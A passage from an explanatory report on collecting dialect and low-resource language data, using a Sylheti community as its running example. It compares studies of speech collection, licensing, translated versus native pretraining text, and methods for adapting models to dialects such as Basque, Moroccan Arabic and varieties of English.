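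The study is therefore good evidence that Wikipedia is a poor source for a language when bots have filled that language's edition with articles. It is weaker evidence that original writing captures more culture than translation. That is still likely, simply because a paragraph about weddings can describe wedding customs that a translated hotel review would not mention.

### Choosing dialects and recruiting speakers

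A team should list the districts and dialects it wants to cover and set a minimum number of speakers for each. Otherwise, most of the text and speech will come from the people who are easiest to find, usually students in the capital.

Even a careful project can cover dialects unevenly. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan part of African Next Voices, a programme that has recorded speech in several African countries. The team collected about 3,000 hours of speech in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. The two main dialects of Dholuo each supplied about half the data for that language. But all the Somali came from the northern variety, which is also the written standard, and the Kalenjin came from two dialect groups that cover 60–70% of speakers. The team gave priority to dialects common in formal media so that more people would understand the result.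 That is reasonable for a voice service, but it repeats the imbalance that a dialect project is meant to correct.

Wanzare and colleagues recruited through local mobilisers, often respected figures in the community, and set quotas for age and gender. They wanted at least 15% of contributors in each of five age groups, which would put at least 45% at 40 or above. Among contributors whose age is known, only about 9% were over 40. About 64% of all contributors had been to college or university, and 2.6% had only primary schooling. The recording app may have contributed to the imbalance, because it crashed on older, cheaper phones and worked badly where the network was weak.

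Recruiting online brings other problems. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye et al., 2025) describes the South African part of the same programme, which recruited through digital campaigns, community outreach and universities. To prevent fraud, the South African project required identity documents and a facial check. Such checks can put honest people off, and in Kenya many participants were uneasy about giving even an ID or phone number. The South African recordings in isiNdebele include nobody aged 50 or over.

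When contributors have to write text, skill requirements narrow the pool further. Cahyawijaya and colleagues had 892 applicants, of whom 127 met their requirements and 83 agreed to continue. The requirements included education and experience with language, which helps quality but favours people who have spent years writing the standard variety.

Projects need a clear payment rule before recording starts. The Kenyan project paid speakers 2,000 shillings ($16) for each hour of accepted audio. In its pilot, speakers read about 350 sentences in an hour of recording, but an hour of accepted audio required 800 to 1,000. A speaker could therefore work for two or three hours to earn the hourly rate. Paying only for accepted audio also means that speakers earn nothing for recordings rejected because of a noisy house or a bad microphone. Many participants had expected cash on the day, so the organisers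 had to explain the payment schedule during training.

### Choosing prompts that draw out local matter

A translated prompt can carry foreign assumptions into the answer. Kenyan staff wrote prompts in English or Swahili and then translated them. In South Africa, each language team wrote at least 2,000 prompts directly in its own language. Marivate and colleagues trained the writers to ask questions such as "What is your favourite fruit, and why?", because without "and why" most people would only name a fruit.

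The wording of a question can also pull speakers towards the standard variety. If it contains the standard word for "bride", many people will repeat it. Pictures avoid this, and Diack and colleagues asked people to describe images that covered at least 50 topics. But a photograph of a wedding draws out words for clothes and food, and little about who must visit whom beforehand. A team near Sylhet could start with pictures and follow with an open request, such as "Tell me about the last wedding in your family and how the two sides prepared for it."

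The mix of topics also affects which vocabulary a corpus covers. Wanzare and colleagues devoted 40% of their data to farming and food because they expected services for farmers to use it. The resulting text will have many words for maize diseases and fewer for family quarrels.

### Writing, recording and transcribing

People who learned to write at school often write in the standard variety even when asked for dialect. The instructions should state plainly that no spelling is wrong and include two or three real examples in different spellings.

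Volunteers can also write a large collection if each task is short. The research lab of the AI company Cohere released the Aya Dataset in 2024, with about 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. Some 3,000 people in 119 countries used a website to write new pairs, improve existing ones or rate other people's work. The dataset averages about 3,100 pairs per language, which is useful for post-training but very little for pre-training. Because volunteers choose how much to do, some languages received far more pairs than others.

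Recorded speech preserves more of the dialect, provided people talk freely. Reading aloud mostly reproduces text the organisers already had. Marivate and colleagues trained one speech recogniser on their own mixture of read and spontaneous speech, and another on NCHLT, an older South African corpus of read speech. The table shows word error rates, the number of wrong, missing or added words per 100 spoken.

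| Training data | Errors on the new recordings | Errors on NCHLT |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings | 24 | 29 |
| NCHLT | 71 | 14 |

The recogniser trained only on read speech nearly failed on the new recordings. This may be because the new speech is spontaneous, but the new corpus is also about five times larger and covers more subjects.

Dialect is most easily lost in transcription. If a Scottish speaker says "I dinnae ken" and the transcriber types "I don't know", the dialect remains only in the audio. Diack and colleagues had transcribers use the standard local spelling. This makes transcripts consistent, and two transcribers differed on only 4.8% of characters, but a language model trained on the text would be exposed to less of the variation. The Kenyan transcribers transcribed speech word for word and marked words from other languages, though they too followed spelling rules for each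 language. In *Building African Voices* (2022), the team encountered alternate spellings in Luo and Suba, and changed its prompts after recording to match what people had said.

The safest way to transcribe a dialect is to write two lines, one close to the speaker's pronunciation and one in the standard spelling. This takes longer, but it produces the matching pairs needed to test filters and tokenizers.

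Software can do only part of the transcription. Diack and colleagues trained three speech recognisers on WAXAL, and the best still made about 42 errors per 100 words on average across 19 languages. For the South African languages, the best recogniser trained on all of them made 15 errors per 100 words. A transcriber could usefully correct a draft with 15 errors per 100 words, but might work faster from scratch than from a draft with 42.

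### Checking and documenting

Checks should catch bad material without removing natural speech. Cahyawijaya and colleagues searched the web for copied paragraphs and sent back any pair whose texts differed by less than 30%. They also required that Indonesian words make up less than 30% of a paragraph. Such a limit stops people from writing in the national language, but it can exclude someone who naturally mixes it with their own. Writers may now also paste in a chatbot's answer, which a web search won't find, so a speaker from the same district should read a sample.

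Read speech needs to be checked against its script. In one South African recording, the speaker translated an English script into isiZulu while reading. The recogniser transcribed the isiZulu, which was marked wrong because it did not match the script. Unscripted speech is more often unusable for reasons such as background noise. The Kenyan validators rejected 6–17% of it, depending on the language, compared with 1.5–5% of read speech.

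Collectors should label each item with the speaker's dialect, district, age group and schooling, the prompt, and whether the person read, wrote or spoke freely. Nobody can study dialect coverage later without these labels. Diack and colleagues list age, gender and recording environment among the attributes of WAXAL's natural speech, but not dialect or region. They acknowledge that the recordings may not capture the full range of dialects. In Kenya, about 40% of contributors have no recorded age, mostly because the records for read speech lack it.

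The team should also split the material by speaker so that nobody appears in both the training and test sets. Otherwise a model can score well by learning individual speakers' habits.

### What a million words is good for

If 200 people around Sylhet each wrote 50 paragraphs of 100 words, they would produce a million words, or about two million tokens at two tokens per word. That is 0.002% of a pre-training run of 100 billion tokens. Repeating the text ten times would raise its share to only 0.02%, so a developer shouldn't expect much from simply adding it to the training mix.

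A million words is plenty for other purposes. The team could keep the 1,000 paragraphs by 20 of the writers for tests and use the other 9,000 to train a language identifier, which can work with a few dozen examples. The identifier could then find more Sylheti in the crawl. The same 9,000 paragraphs could also help tune a model already trained on Bengali.

At the Indonesian writers' target of 100 to 160 paragraphs a week, writing 50 would take two or three days. Recruiting enough writers is harder than the writing itself. If only 83 of every 892 applicants take part, 200 writers would require about 2,150 applicants. Twenty people could instead write 500 paragraphs each in three to five weeks, but the collection would then reflect only their habits, and a model might learn one writer's spelling as a feature of the dialect.

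Kenyan rates give a rough idea of the price. Sentence writers there received 10 shillings (about 8 cents) a sentence. At 12 words per sentence, a million words would cost about $6,400. A million words of speech, at 100 words a minute, would require 167 hours of audio. If the rates for the speaker, transcriber and reviewer are all per hour of audio, they add up to about $81 an hour, or $13,500 in total. Neither total includes staff, travel or software.

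### The large programmes in late 2026

African Next Voices, one of the largest efforts, had recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages across Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa by September 2025, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, or about $244 per recorded hour. The true cost was probably higher, because Meta also contributed money. The programme aims to record tens of thousands of hours in up to 20 languages, according to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a paper on speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages.

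WAXAL has more audio, but only about a sixth of it is transcribed. Five African organisations collected the recordings between 2021 and 2024 with Google's support. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* reported 11,000 hours in 21 languages at the first release, and the collection has grown since. The paper doesn't report the collection's cost.

| Collection | Hours | Languages | Dialect information | Licence |
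|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices, Kenya | 3,005 | 5 | Labels for nearly all recordings | CC BY 4.0, through a request form |
| African Next Voices, South Africa | About 3,000 | 7 | No breakdown in the paper | CC BY 4.0 |
| WAXAL | Over 14,100, with 2,340 transcribed | 27 | No label on natural speech | CC BY 4.0 |

India's Project Vaani puts more emphasis on dialect. Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that Google has been funding the project to collect over 150,000 hours of audio across every district of the country. India has nearly 800 districts, so an even split would give each about 190 hours. Sampling by district is better for finding unlisted dialects than starting from a list of languages, because the organisers don't have to know in advance what people speak. However, the 150,000 hours are a goal,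 and audio without transcripts is of limited use for training a text model.

These programmes mainly serve speech recognition. At 100 words per minute of speech, transcribing all 9,000 hours of African Next Voices would produce about 54 million words. That averages three million per language, which is still small for pre-training. Smaller projects are adding to the supply. In August 2026, the LINGUA Africa programme selected 26 projects covering more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*). Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations (Barker, 2026, *Africa's AI challenge*).

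The Gates Foundation brought many of these groups together on 21 September 2026. The joint commitment, Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a goal that an estimated 3.4 billion people will be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The 60 or so signatories include:

- AI and technology companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, NVIDIA and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, along with the OpenAI Foundation
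- language and data groups: AI4Bharat, Data Science Nigeria, Digital Umuganda, Karya, Masakhane and Mozilla Data Collective
- public bodies: UNICEF, the World Bank Group, Britain's Foreign Office and Senegal's telecommunications ministry

Meta and the large Chinese developers are not among the signatories. Those who signed promise open data, honest benchmarks and working tools, but the text sets no target for hours or dialects. A secretariat will track each signatory's promises, though Pollard reports that the coalition's governance was still unsettled. One signatory, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), has called on developers to test their systems on low-resource languages. Without such tests, a developer could count Bengali as served even if nothing had improved for the village near Sylhet.

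### Open release or community control

All three African collections in the table use CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the material as long as they credit its source. Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, uses CC0, which doesn't require credit. Supporters of open release want a student in Dhaka to have the same access to data as Google. Marivate and colleagues note that researchers in poorer countries often can't obtain restricted data. Ranathunga gives the example of Sri Lanka, where the government can build translation systems on her team's data and models instead of starting from scratch.

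Supporters of community control object that giving everyone the same permission to use recordings doesn't benefit everyone equally. A foreign company can turn free recordings into a product and sell it to the speakers who made them. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs Mozilla Data Collective, told Pollard that the industry's "original sin" was training on language data scraped from the internet. Her platform lets communities share data on terms they choose.

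Two newer licences try to return some of the value. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) sets different terms for users in Africa and other developing countries than for users elsewhere, who can be asked to share benefits. The Esethu License puts licensing income into more data and local jobs. These licences make the data harder to use, because a developer has to check who qualifies, negotiate or pay, and keep the material separate from data with other terms. There is also little evidence that such income will arrive. The Esethu collection that Marivate and colleagues list has nine hours of speech from eight people.

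A community loses its bargaining power when its data is released openly. WAXAL's African partners own the data they collected, but under CC BY they can't withdraw permission from someone who already has a copy and follows the terms. The Kenyan and South African teams add statements against uses such as surveillance or voice cloning, but these may be hard to enforce because the licence itself allows any purpose. Marivate and colleagues chose CC BY and acknowledge that their choice shows the shortcomings of standard licences.

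Much of the dispute depends on whether a developer would pay for the data or leave it out. Developers seem more likely to leave out two million tokens of Sylheti than to pay for them, so a team that wants every chatbot to answer questions about the custom should probably release ordinary paragraphs openly. Misuse of recorded voices, religious songs and family stories could do more harm, and the speakers may not want them in every product, so a team can keep that material under community terms while releasing the ordinary text.

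Before recording anything, speakers should decide how their words and voices may be used. The consent form should ask separately about publishing text, publishing voices and training commercial models. It should also explain that deleting a recording later won't remove it from a model already trained on it.

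## Deciding how far translated text can stand in for native text

Speakers can write only a tiny fraction of the text that pre-training needs, but machine translation can produce 100 billion tokens in weeks. A developer runs good English web pages through a translation model and trains on the output as if people had written it in the target language. Small translation models reduce the compute and electricity this takes. In *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026), which presents a translated corpus in 36 languages, the smallest translation models needed roughly 4,600 GPU-hours and 1,200 kilowatt-hours per language.

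The subject matter stays English, though. A page about booking a wedding venue in Ohio is still about Ohio after translation into Bengali, and it won't mention putting turmeric paste on the bride, as a page about a Bengali wedding might. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes that translated corpora inherit their source's content, so they lack the names, conventions and cultural knowledge of the target language's speakers. Idioms also become rarer, because a translator turns "kick the bucket" into the ordinary Bengali verb for "die" and has little reason to use a Bengali idiom where the English is plain. Translation models mostly learn from standard text and write the standard variety, so translating more English into Bengali won't produce any Sylheti.

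Translated text also has a recognisable style, called translationese, with a narrower vocabulary, fewer idioms and sentence structures borrowed from the source language. A model trained on it can learn the same style.

### MultiSynt/MT: 155 million pages in 36 languages

Idahl and colleagues started with 155 million English documents, about 100 billion tokens, drawn at random from the part of the Nemotron-CC web collection that a quality classifier had scored highest. They translated the documents into 36 languages with small sentence-by-sentence translation models, and also used larger language models for 16 of those languages. Counting one translation per language, the corpus has 4.8 trillion tokens. All the languages are spoken in Europe or on its borders, so neither Bengali nor Swahili is included. The table gives sizes in billions of tokens.

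| Language | Translated text | Native text in HPLT 3.0 | In the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 178.4 | 1.0 | No |
| Irish | 167.0 | 1.1 | No |
| Icelandic | 152.1 | 6.1 | No |
| Danish | 122.0 | 62.7 | Yes |
| Swedish | 118.6 | 111.8 | Yes |
| Dutch | 118.1 | 173.4 | Yes |
| Italian | 111.9 | 335.5 | Yes |
| Portuguese | 107.5 | 318.9 | Yes |

To compare translated and native text, the team trained models of about 2 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with the same design, tokenizer and settings. Some trained on translated text and others on native text from HPLT 2.0, an earlier release of the web corpus in the table. Averaged over five languages, the models trained on translated text matched the native models' final score after about 28 billion tokens, 72% fewer than the native models used. After 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher than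 the native models in relative terms.

This doesn't show that translation improves text, because the English pages were also of higher quality. They had passed a strict filter, and the native pages had not passed an equivalent one. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that source quality could explain the whole gain. They add that developers working in a smaller language would otherwise have only the little native text that survives equally strict filtering. That is a good reason to use translated text, but it doesn't show how much a model loses by learning from translations.

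The tests probably favoured translated text too, since many of them were translated from English. For one science exam, an average of 82% of the 20 training documents most similar to each question came from the translated corpus. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation. The team removed English documents that overlapped with the tests, and a smaller model trained on the rest did just as well.

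The languages that gained the most text from translation are untested. Maltese has 182 times as much translated text as native text, but the main comparison included only languages with more than 60 billion native tokens. Translations into Maltese may also be worse than translations into higher-resource languages. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* studied translation into English, where translation systems are strongest, and warns that the effects of translated text may be larger in low-resource languages.

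The evidence on fluency is mixed. An AI judge, DeepSeek V3.1, rated the models trained on translated text at least as fluent as those trained on native text. But when people compared two continuations without knowing which model had written them, they chose the native-text model more often in five of six languages. They made only 482 judgements, about half in Swedish, so this result is preliminary. Even so, speakers are better placed than an AI judge to notice translationese.

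### Norwegian idioms and quiz questions

For Norwegian, Idahl and colleagues could use NorEval, a set of tests that people had written or adapted in the language. They compared two models trained on native Norwegian text with two trained on translations, testing each at 11 points during training. In NorIdiom, the model has to complete an idiom. NRK-Quiz-QA has multiple-choice questions from the public broadcaster's quizzes, many of them about Norway.

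The models trained on native text led on both tests throughout training, in both Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written standards of Norwegian. They also finished ahead on average across all 33 versions of the tasks. The models trained on translations did better late in training on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests, one of common sense and one of elementary science.

The native models' lead on idioms and quizzes is more convincing because the translations came from better source pages, which should have helped the models trained on them. The evidence is limited to small models in one well-documented language, with a single training run for each. In a language with much less native text, the native training data would contain fewer idioms, so the native model's lead could be smaller.

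### Native text after translated text

Most developers can use both kinds of text. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated educational English web pages into nine languages. They trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 1.5 trillion tokens of the translations and the English originals. It did well on common reasoning tests, most of them adapted from English. In Swahili, for example, it averaged 44.4%, compared with 40.2% for a version of Google's Gemma twice its size.

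TransWebLLM did much worse on COPAL-ID, a test written by Indonesians about causes and effects in local daily life. It scored 48.84%, no better than guessing between the two options. Wang and colleagues then trained it on about 90 billion more tokens, half of them general web text, and the score rose to 57.61%. They divided the 45 billion tokens of web text equally among ten languages, so only about 4.5 billion were Indonesian, including repeats. Two models built for Southeast Asian languages still scored higher, at 61.5% and 62.6%.

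Adding general web text raised scores by 10.2 points in standard Indonesian and 7.3 points in Jakarta's colloquial Indonesian. It may have helped the standard variety more, but the published scores are consistent with a test of only 559 questions, so the difference could be chance. The web text also raised the model's average on French grammar and vocabulary from 65.1% to 74.8%. The team didn't try training on another 90 billion tokens of translations alone, but after 1.5 trillion tokens, more translated text would be unlikely to produce gains this large.

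*Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* tested the same sequence on smaller models, with 124 to 774 million parameters. Its main measure was loss on unseen native text, where a lower loss means better prediction. In Indonesian, training on 2.9 billion translated tokens and then 1 billion native tokens gave a lower loss than training on the 1 billion native tokens alone. In Tamil, 4.8 billion translated tokens followed by 2.5 billion native tokens gave a lower loss than 5 billion native tokens. By this measure, translated text could replace at least half of the 5 billion native Tamil tokens.

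The Tamil result is surprising because the translations were poor. On a standard test, the translation model's BLEU score was 4.6 for Tamil and 38.7 for Indonesian. BLEU underrates translations into languages with long, variable words, but the gap is large. A model can apparently learn useful patterns from bad translations and correct some of the errors when it trains on native text. Simplifying the English before translation raised the loss, probably because it made the text less varied, so developers should translate the original pages.

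Lower loss didn't carry over to every task. The table shows accuracy at recognising toxic Indonesian text, averaged so that each category counts equally.

| Pre-training | 124 million parameters | 355 million | 774 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native text only | 52.6 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| Translated text only | 42.5 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| Translated text, then native | 47.6 | 49.5 | 48.3 |

The paper reports that the native-only models lead by 3–11 points across all its versions. All the models learned the task from the same machine-translated English examples, so the lead must come from pre-training. However, the native-only models were pre-trained on 4.3 billion native tokens and the others on at most 1 billion, so the native-only models' data contained far more Indonesian insults and slang. The lead therefore doesn't prove that translated text did harm.

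### Rewriting scarce text in Chichewa and Māori

Some languages have fewer than a billion native tokens. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), short for "Bring Your Own Language", presents a method from Microsoft and applies it to Chichewa and Māori. The team used GPT-5 to rewrite the native web text more clearly, then mixed equal parts of this text, rewritten English pages, and translations of those pages into the target language. They continued pre-training Google's Gemma 3 on the mix, which came to 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori.

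The 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 40.0 to 51.8 in Chichewa and from 36.1 to 47.7 in Māori, slightly above the original 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3's average in both languages. The 12-billion-parameter model gained about 7 points in each.

Zamir and colleagues also trained the smaller Chichewa model on simpler mixes. The table averages their published scores separately for tests translated by people and by software.

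| Training text | All 13 scores | 4 scores, human-translated tests | 9 scores, machine-translated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Gemma 3) | 40.0 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| Native web text | 48.8 | 47.5 | 49.3 |
| Native text, rewritten | 49.4 | 47.3 | 50.4 |
| With rewritten English added | 49.6 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| With translated English added | 51.8 | 49.3 | 52.9 |

Most of the improvement, 8.8 of 11.9 points, came from native text that nobody had rewritten. Translated text added 2.2 points. Some of that gain may reflect familiarity with the output of Microsoft's Azure translator, which produced both the translated training text and the questions behind the nine machine-translated scores. But scores on the human-translated tests improved as well. Rewriting added 0.7 points overall and nothing on the human-translated tests. Differences this small could come from chance. None of the tests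 was designed to measure knowledge of Malawian or Māori life.

Rewriting also risks erasing dialect features. GPT-5's instructions were to correct grammar and spelling and replace awkward wording, with no mention of dialect. In southern New Zealand, some Māori speakers use *k* where the standard has *ng*, so the tribal name Ngāi Tahu is also written Kāi Tahu. A model told to fix spelling could easily change Kāi to Ngāi. The instructions protected only quotations from scripture, which is already overrepresented in small-language corpora.

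The rewritten text also had to be at least as long as the original and add detail on the same topic. If GPT-5 could not accurately describe wedding customs near Sylhet, it might expand a blog post about a wedding there with customs from Dhaka. The instruction against unrelated facts would not prevent this, because those customs would still be on topic.

Zamir and colleagues didn't test whether rewriting preserved dialect, so nobody knows how much was lost. A team can find out by having a model rewrite 100 confirmed dialect posts and asking speakers which words, endings and details have changed. Since the measured benefit of rewriting was so small, the safer choice is to train on dialect posts as people wrote them, after removing spam and broken formatting.

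For languages with fewer than 5 million words online, BYOL instead uses software to translate a user's question into English, has a strong model answer it, and translates the answer back. For Inuktitut, spoken in northern Canada, translating exam questions into English raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.6 points. Speakers can get answers that draw on the model's English training, but the model still can't answer questions about customs it never learned.

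### How synthetic text returns to later crawls

Synthetic text, meaning text that software has generated or translated, can re-enter training data through the web. If someone trains a chatbot on a translated corpus and publishes its output online, a crawler may collect that output along with unlabelled machine-translated pages. The next developer may then count all of it as native text.

In a small language, even a little leakage of translated text onto the web matters. If 1% of the Maltese translations in MultiSynt/MT reached ordinary web pages, that would be about 1.8 billion tokens, more than all the Maltese in HPLT 3.0. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this feedback risk and mark their corpus as synthetic in its metadata, but a paragraph copied out of the dataset loses that label.

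Repeated training on synthetic text tends to remove rare material first. Suppose a saying would appear n times on average in a body of generated text. If its uses are independent, the chance that it doesn't appear at all is about

P = e^(−n)

If a saying is expected to appear three times in a set of training text, there is a 5% chance that it won't appear at all. If it is expected to appear once, the chance is 37%. A new model trained only on text without the saying won't learn it and is very unlikely to produce it in text for the next model. Fresh native text can bring the saying back, but more translated English probably won't. Developers should therefore keep dated copies of older crawls and add the native text from them to every new training mix. They should also store collections from speakers separately.

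### Choosing by purpose and amount of native text

The table gives suggested uses for translated text, with thresholds from BYOL. The word counts cover only the native text left after removing copies, scripture and obvious translations.

| Purpose | Under 5 million words | 5 million to 2 billion words | Over 2 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | Translate questions into English and answers back | Train on translated text, then on native text | Train mainly on native text and add translations on missing subjects |
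| Natural grammar and style | Have speakers correct the output | Finish training on native text | Use native text |
| Idioms, customs and manners | Collect material from speakers | Use all the native text and collect what is missing | Search the native text first, then collect what is missing |

A dialect's words should be counted separately from those of the standard language. Standard Bengali has plenty of text, but Sylheti probably belongs with the languages that have little. Translated Bengali could help a chatbot explain how to boil drinking water, but information about local wedding customs would still have to come from people in the area. Any team that adds translated text should test the model with questions that native speakers wrote.

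This rule is provisional because it rests on few languages. The idiom and quiz results come only from Norwegian, the local reasoning and toxicity results only from Indonesian, and the results for very small corpora only from Chichewa and Māori. Zamir and colleagues describe their thresholds as indicative. None of these studies established the best ratio of translated to native text or involved training a model for a regional dialect.

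## Training on dialects and keeping cultural content through post-training

Once the team near Sylhet has a million words from speakers, it has to train a model on them. Training methods differ in how much text they need and in what they damage. The model also has to retain its new dialect and local knowledge during post-training, which mostly uses other material.

### Five ways to teach a model a dialect

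Training a regional model from scratch gives developers control over the tokenizer, the filters and each language's share of the mix. But the model has to learn everything from the text they have, including arithmetic and basic facts about the world. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) note in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* that a lack of text has hampered attempts to train models from scratch for single low-resource languages. Most of the Indian models discussed earlier started from an existing model instead.

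Continued pre-training can change all of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the model can learn new words, spellings and facts. It can also forget English, arithmetic and how to follow instructions, because these depend on the same weights.

An adapter is a small set of added weights. The original weights W stay fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices, A and B, that correct a layer's output for an input x:

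output = Wx + BAx

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the weight matrix W has about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank (inner width) of 16, the adapter matrices A and B together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. A team can keep one adapter per dialect, and removing an adapter restores the original model. An adapter's small size limits how much new knowledge it can hold. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier dialect adapters, such as TADA and HyperLoRA, helped models understand dialect but not write it.

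Developers can also label each text with a short marker, such as the dialect's name. The model learns which forms go with which marker, and an application can later add the marker to request that dialect. Finally, developers can include prompts paired with dialect replies in post-training.

| Method | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Regional model from scratch | Billions of tokens | Weak general abilities |
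| Continued pre-training | Millions to billions of tokens of running text | Forgetting other skills |
| Adapter | Often a few thousand examples | Too small for many new facts |
| Dialect labels | Accurate labels on existing text | Wrong labels teach the wrong forms |
| Dialect examples in tuning | Thousands of prompts and replies | Artificial dialect, few new facts |

A team can combine these methods, and most of the projects below do.

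### Local facts learned from Basque text

*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that continued pre-training can teach local facts. Its 4,756 trivia questions have three options each. About half concern the Basque Country, and the rest cover global subjects, such as who wrote the music for James Bond films. Professional translators put the original Basque questions into English.

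The team compared Llama 2, a mostly English model from 2023, with versions that had continued pre-training on Basque text, of which news was the largest part. The table shows percentage accuracy when the questions were in English.

| Llama 2 size | Local, before | Local, after | Global, before | Global, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.5 | 47.7 | 64.3 | 53.3 |
| 13 billion | 43.6 | 56.6 | 70.4 | 67.5 |
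| 70 billion | 49.2 | 62.6 | 77.7 | 73.6 |

After correction for guessing, the largest model's accuracy rose from about 24% to 44% on local questions and fell from 67% to 60% on global ones. The smallest model gained 9 points on local questions but lost 17 on global ones, a poor trade-off for most users.

Facts learned from Basque text were therefore usable in English. The questions came from websites that have since disappeared, so the Basque text might have contained some of the questions. But English scores fell on the global questions, which came from the same websites, so memorised questions probably don't explain the gain.

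The largest model still did slightly better on local questions in Basque (64.9%) than in professionally translated English. When software translated the Basque questions into English, its local score fell to 46.3%, 16 points lower than with professional translation, compared with a gap of 8 points on global questions. Software apparently garbles local names and terms more than global ones. Services that handle very small languages by translating each question into English may therefore lose accuracy on local topics.

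### Forgetting, and how to limit it

Sainz and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and varied the training data. They used 3.5 billion tokens of Basque text, a million English instructions generated by the original model, and Basque translations of those instructions. To judge the results, 1,680 Basque speakers made a total of 12,890 comparisons between pairs of replies. The speakers' rating below works like a chess rating, and the other columns show percentage accuracy.

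| Training added to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Local facts, asked in Basque | Basque grammar | English maths | Spanish maths | Speakers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 78.8 | 722 |
| Basque instructions | 43.0 | 83.7 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 918 |
| Basque text | 66.3 | 92.7 | 68.4 | 61.2 | 942 |
| Basque text, English instructions | 65.2 | 91.4 | 81.2 | 73.2 | 1,038 |
| Basque text, instructions in both | 65.6 | 92.3 | 84.8 | 72.8 | 1,050 |

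Basque instructions alone improved the model's grammar but not its knowledge of the Basque Country, probably because they were translated from English and contained little about the region. The model learned local facts only from the Basque text.

Training on Basque text alone lowered the model's English maths score by 19 points. Mixing in English instructions reduced the drop to 6 points. The model had generated those instructions itself, so a small team can do the same without the developer's original training data. Spanish scores also fell, although none of the added training data was in Spanish, so teams should also test languages they didn't intend to change.

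The average score across all 14 Basque tests rose by only 1.5 points when the team added English and Basque instructions to the Basque text. Speakers noticed a much larger improvement, and the rating rose from 942 to 1,050.

The training did less damage to the larger model. After training on Basque text and English instructions, the 70-billion-parameter version's score on local facts rose from 53.5% to 77.7%, ahead of GPT-4o (74.8%) and behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet (80.5%). Its English maths score stayed at 94.8%. These models are old by late 2026, but the pattern of gains and losses is probably still useful to a team adapting a small open model.

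Every model in the study was instructed to reply in formal, standard Basque, so the ratings don't measure how well the models handle regional speech. The Basque text was also about 1,750 times larger than the two million tokens the team near Sylhet might collect. That team could teach a model the customs its speakers described, perhaps by repeating the text in training, but shouldn't expect gains as broad as those in the Basque study.

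### One small model for Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic

*NileChat* (2025) presents a 3-billion-parameter model for Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic. A larger model wrote some of the training text in dialect, given a persona, some local context and a local expression. The developers tuned one version for each dialect, then merged the two versions' weights into one model.

The table shows reading comprehension accuracy as a percentage and translation quality from English as a chrF score, which measures shared letter sequences on a scale of 0 to 100.

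| Version | Reading Moroccan | Reading Egyptian | Translating into Moroccan | Translating into Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 64.4 | 70.9 | 23.1 | 43.9 |
| Moroccan | 70.7 | 72.6 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Merged | 70.3 | 72.7 | 33.9 | 44.4 |

The merged model scored about as well as the better of the two versions at reading both dialects. Its score for translating into Moroccan fell by 3.6 points but was still far above the Egyptian version's. That loss is reasonable for a developer who can't afford to run a separate model for each dialect.

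The Egyptian version of *NileChat* could answer most questions about Moroccan passages, but its Moroccan translations were poor. Training on a related dialect therefore seems to help more with reading than with writing. Both tests use text originally written in English, so they don't measure local knowledge. Generated training text is also limited to customs the generating model has already learned. Larger Arabic models from 2026 do much better on dialect questions, so *NileChat* is useful mainly as evidence about model merging.

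### DiaLLM and three varieties of English

*DiaLLM*, published in July 2026, compares the stages of training more closely. Painter and colleagues continued pre-training three open models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, which samples speech and writing from many countries. They used 18 varieties, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English.

Training then took two routes. Implicit adaptation used ordinary instruction tuning, followed by preference training that didn't target any one variety. Explicit adaptation targeted Australian, Indian or Northern British English throughout. For the explicit route, software rewrote standard replies to include grammatical features of the target variety, producing 11,800 to 18,400 examples per variety.

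The preference training came in three forms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the model pairs of replies and makes the dialect one more probable relative to the standard one. In the other two, GRPO and GSPO, the model writes four replies to a prompt, and training favours those with the highest reward:

reward = 0.8 × dialect features + 0.1 × COMET + 0.1 × text similarity

A classifier supplies the first term by checking for up to 135 features listed in an atlas of English varieties. The other two terms penalise replies that differ in meaning from a reference answer.

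Painter and colleagues conclude that the earlier training stages determine how well a model handles dialect input, while preference training mainly changes how it writes. The table shows implicit-route scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks in standard English, and VALUE, the same tasks in African American English.

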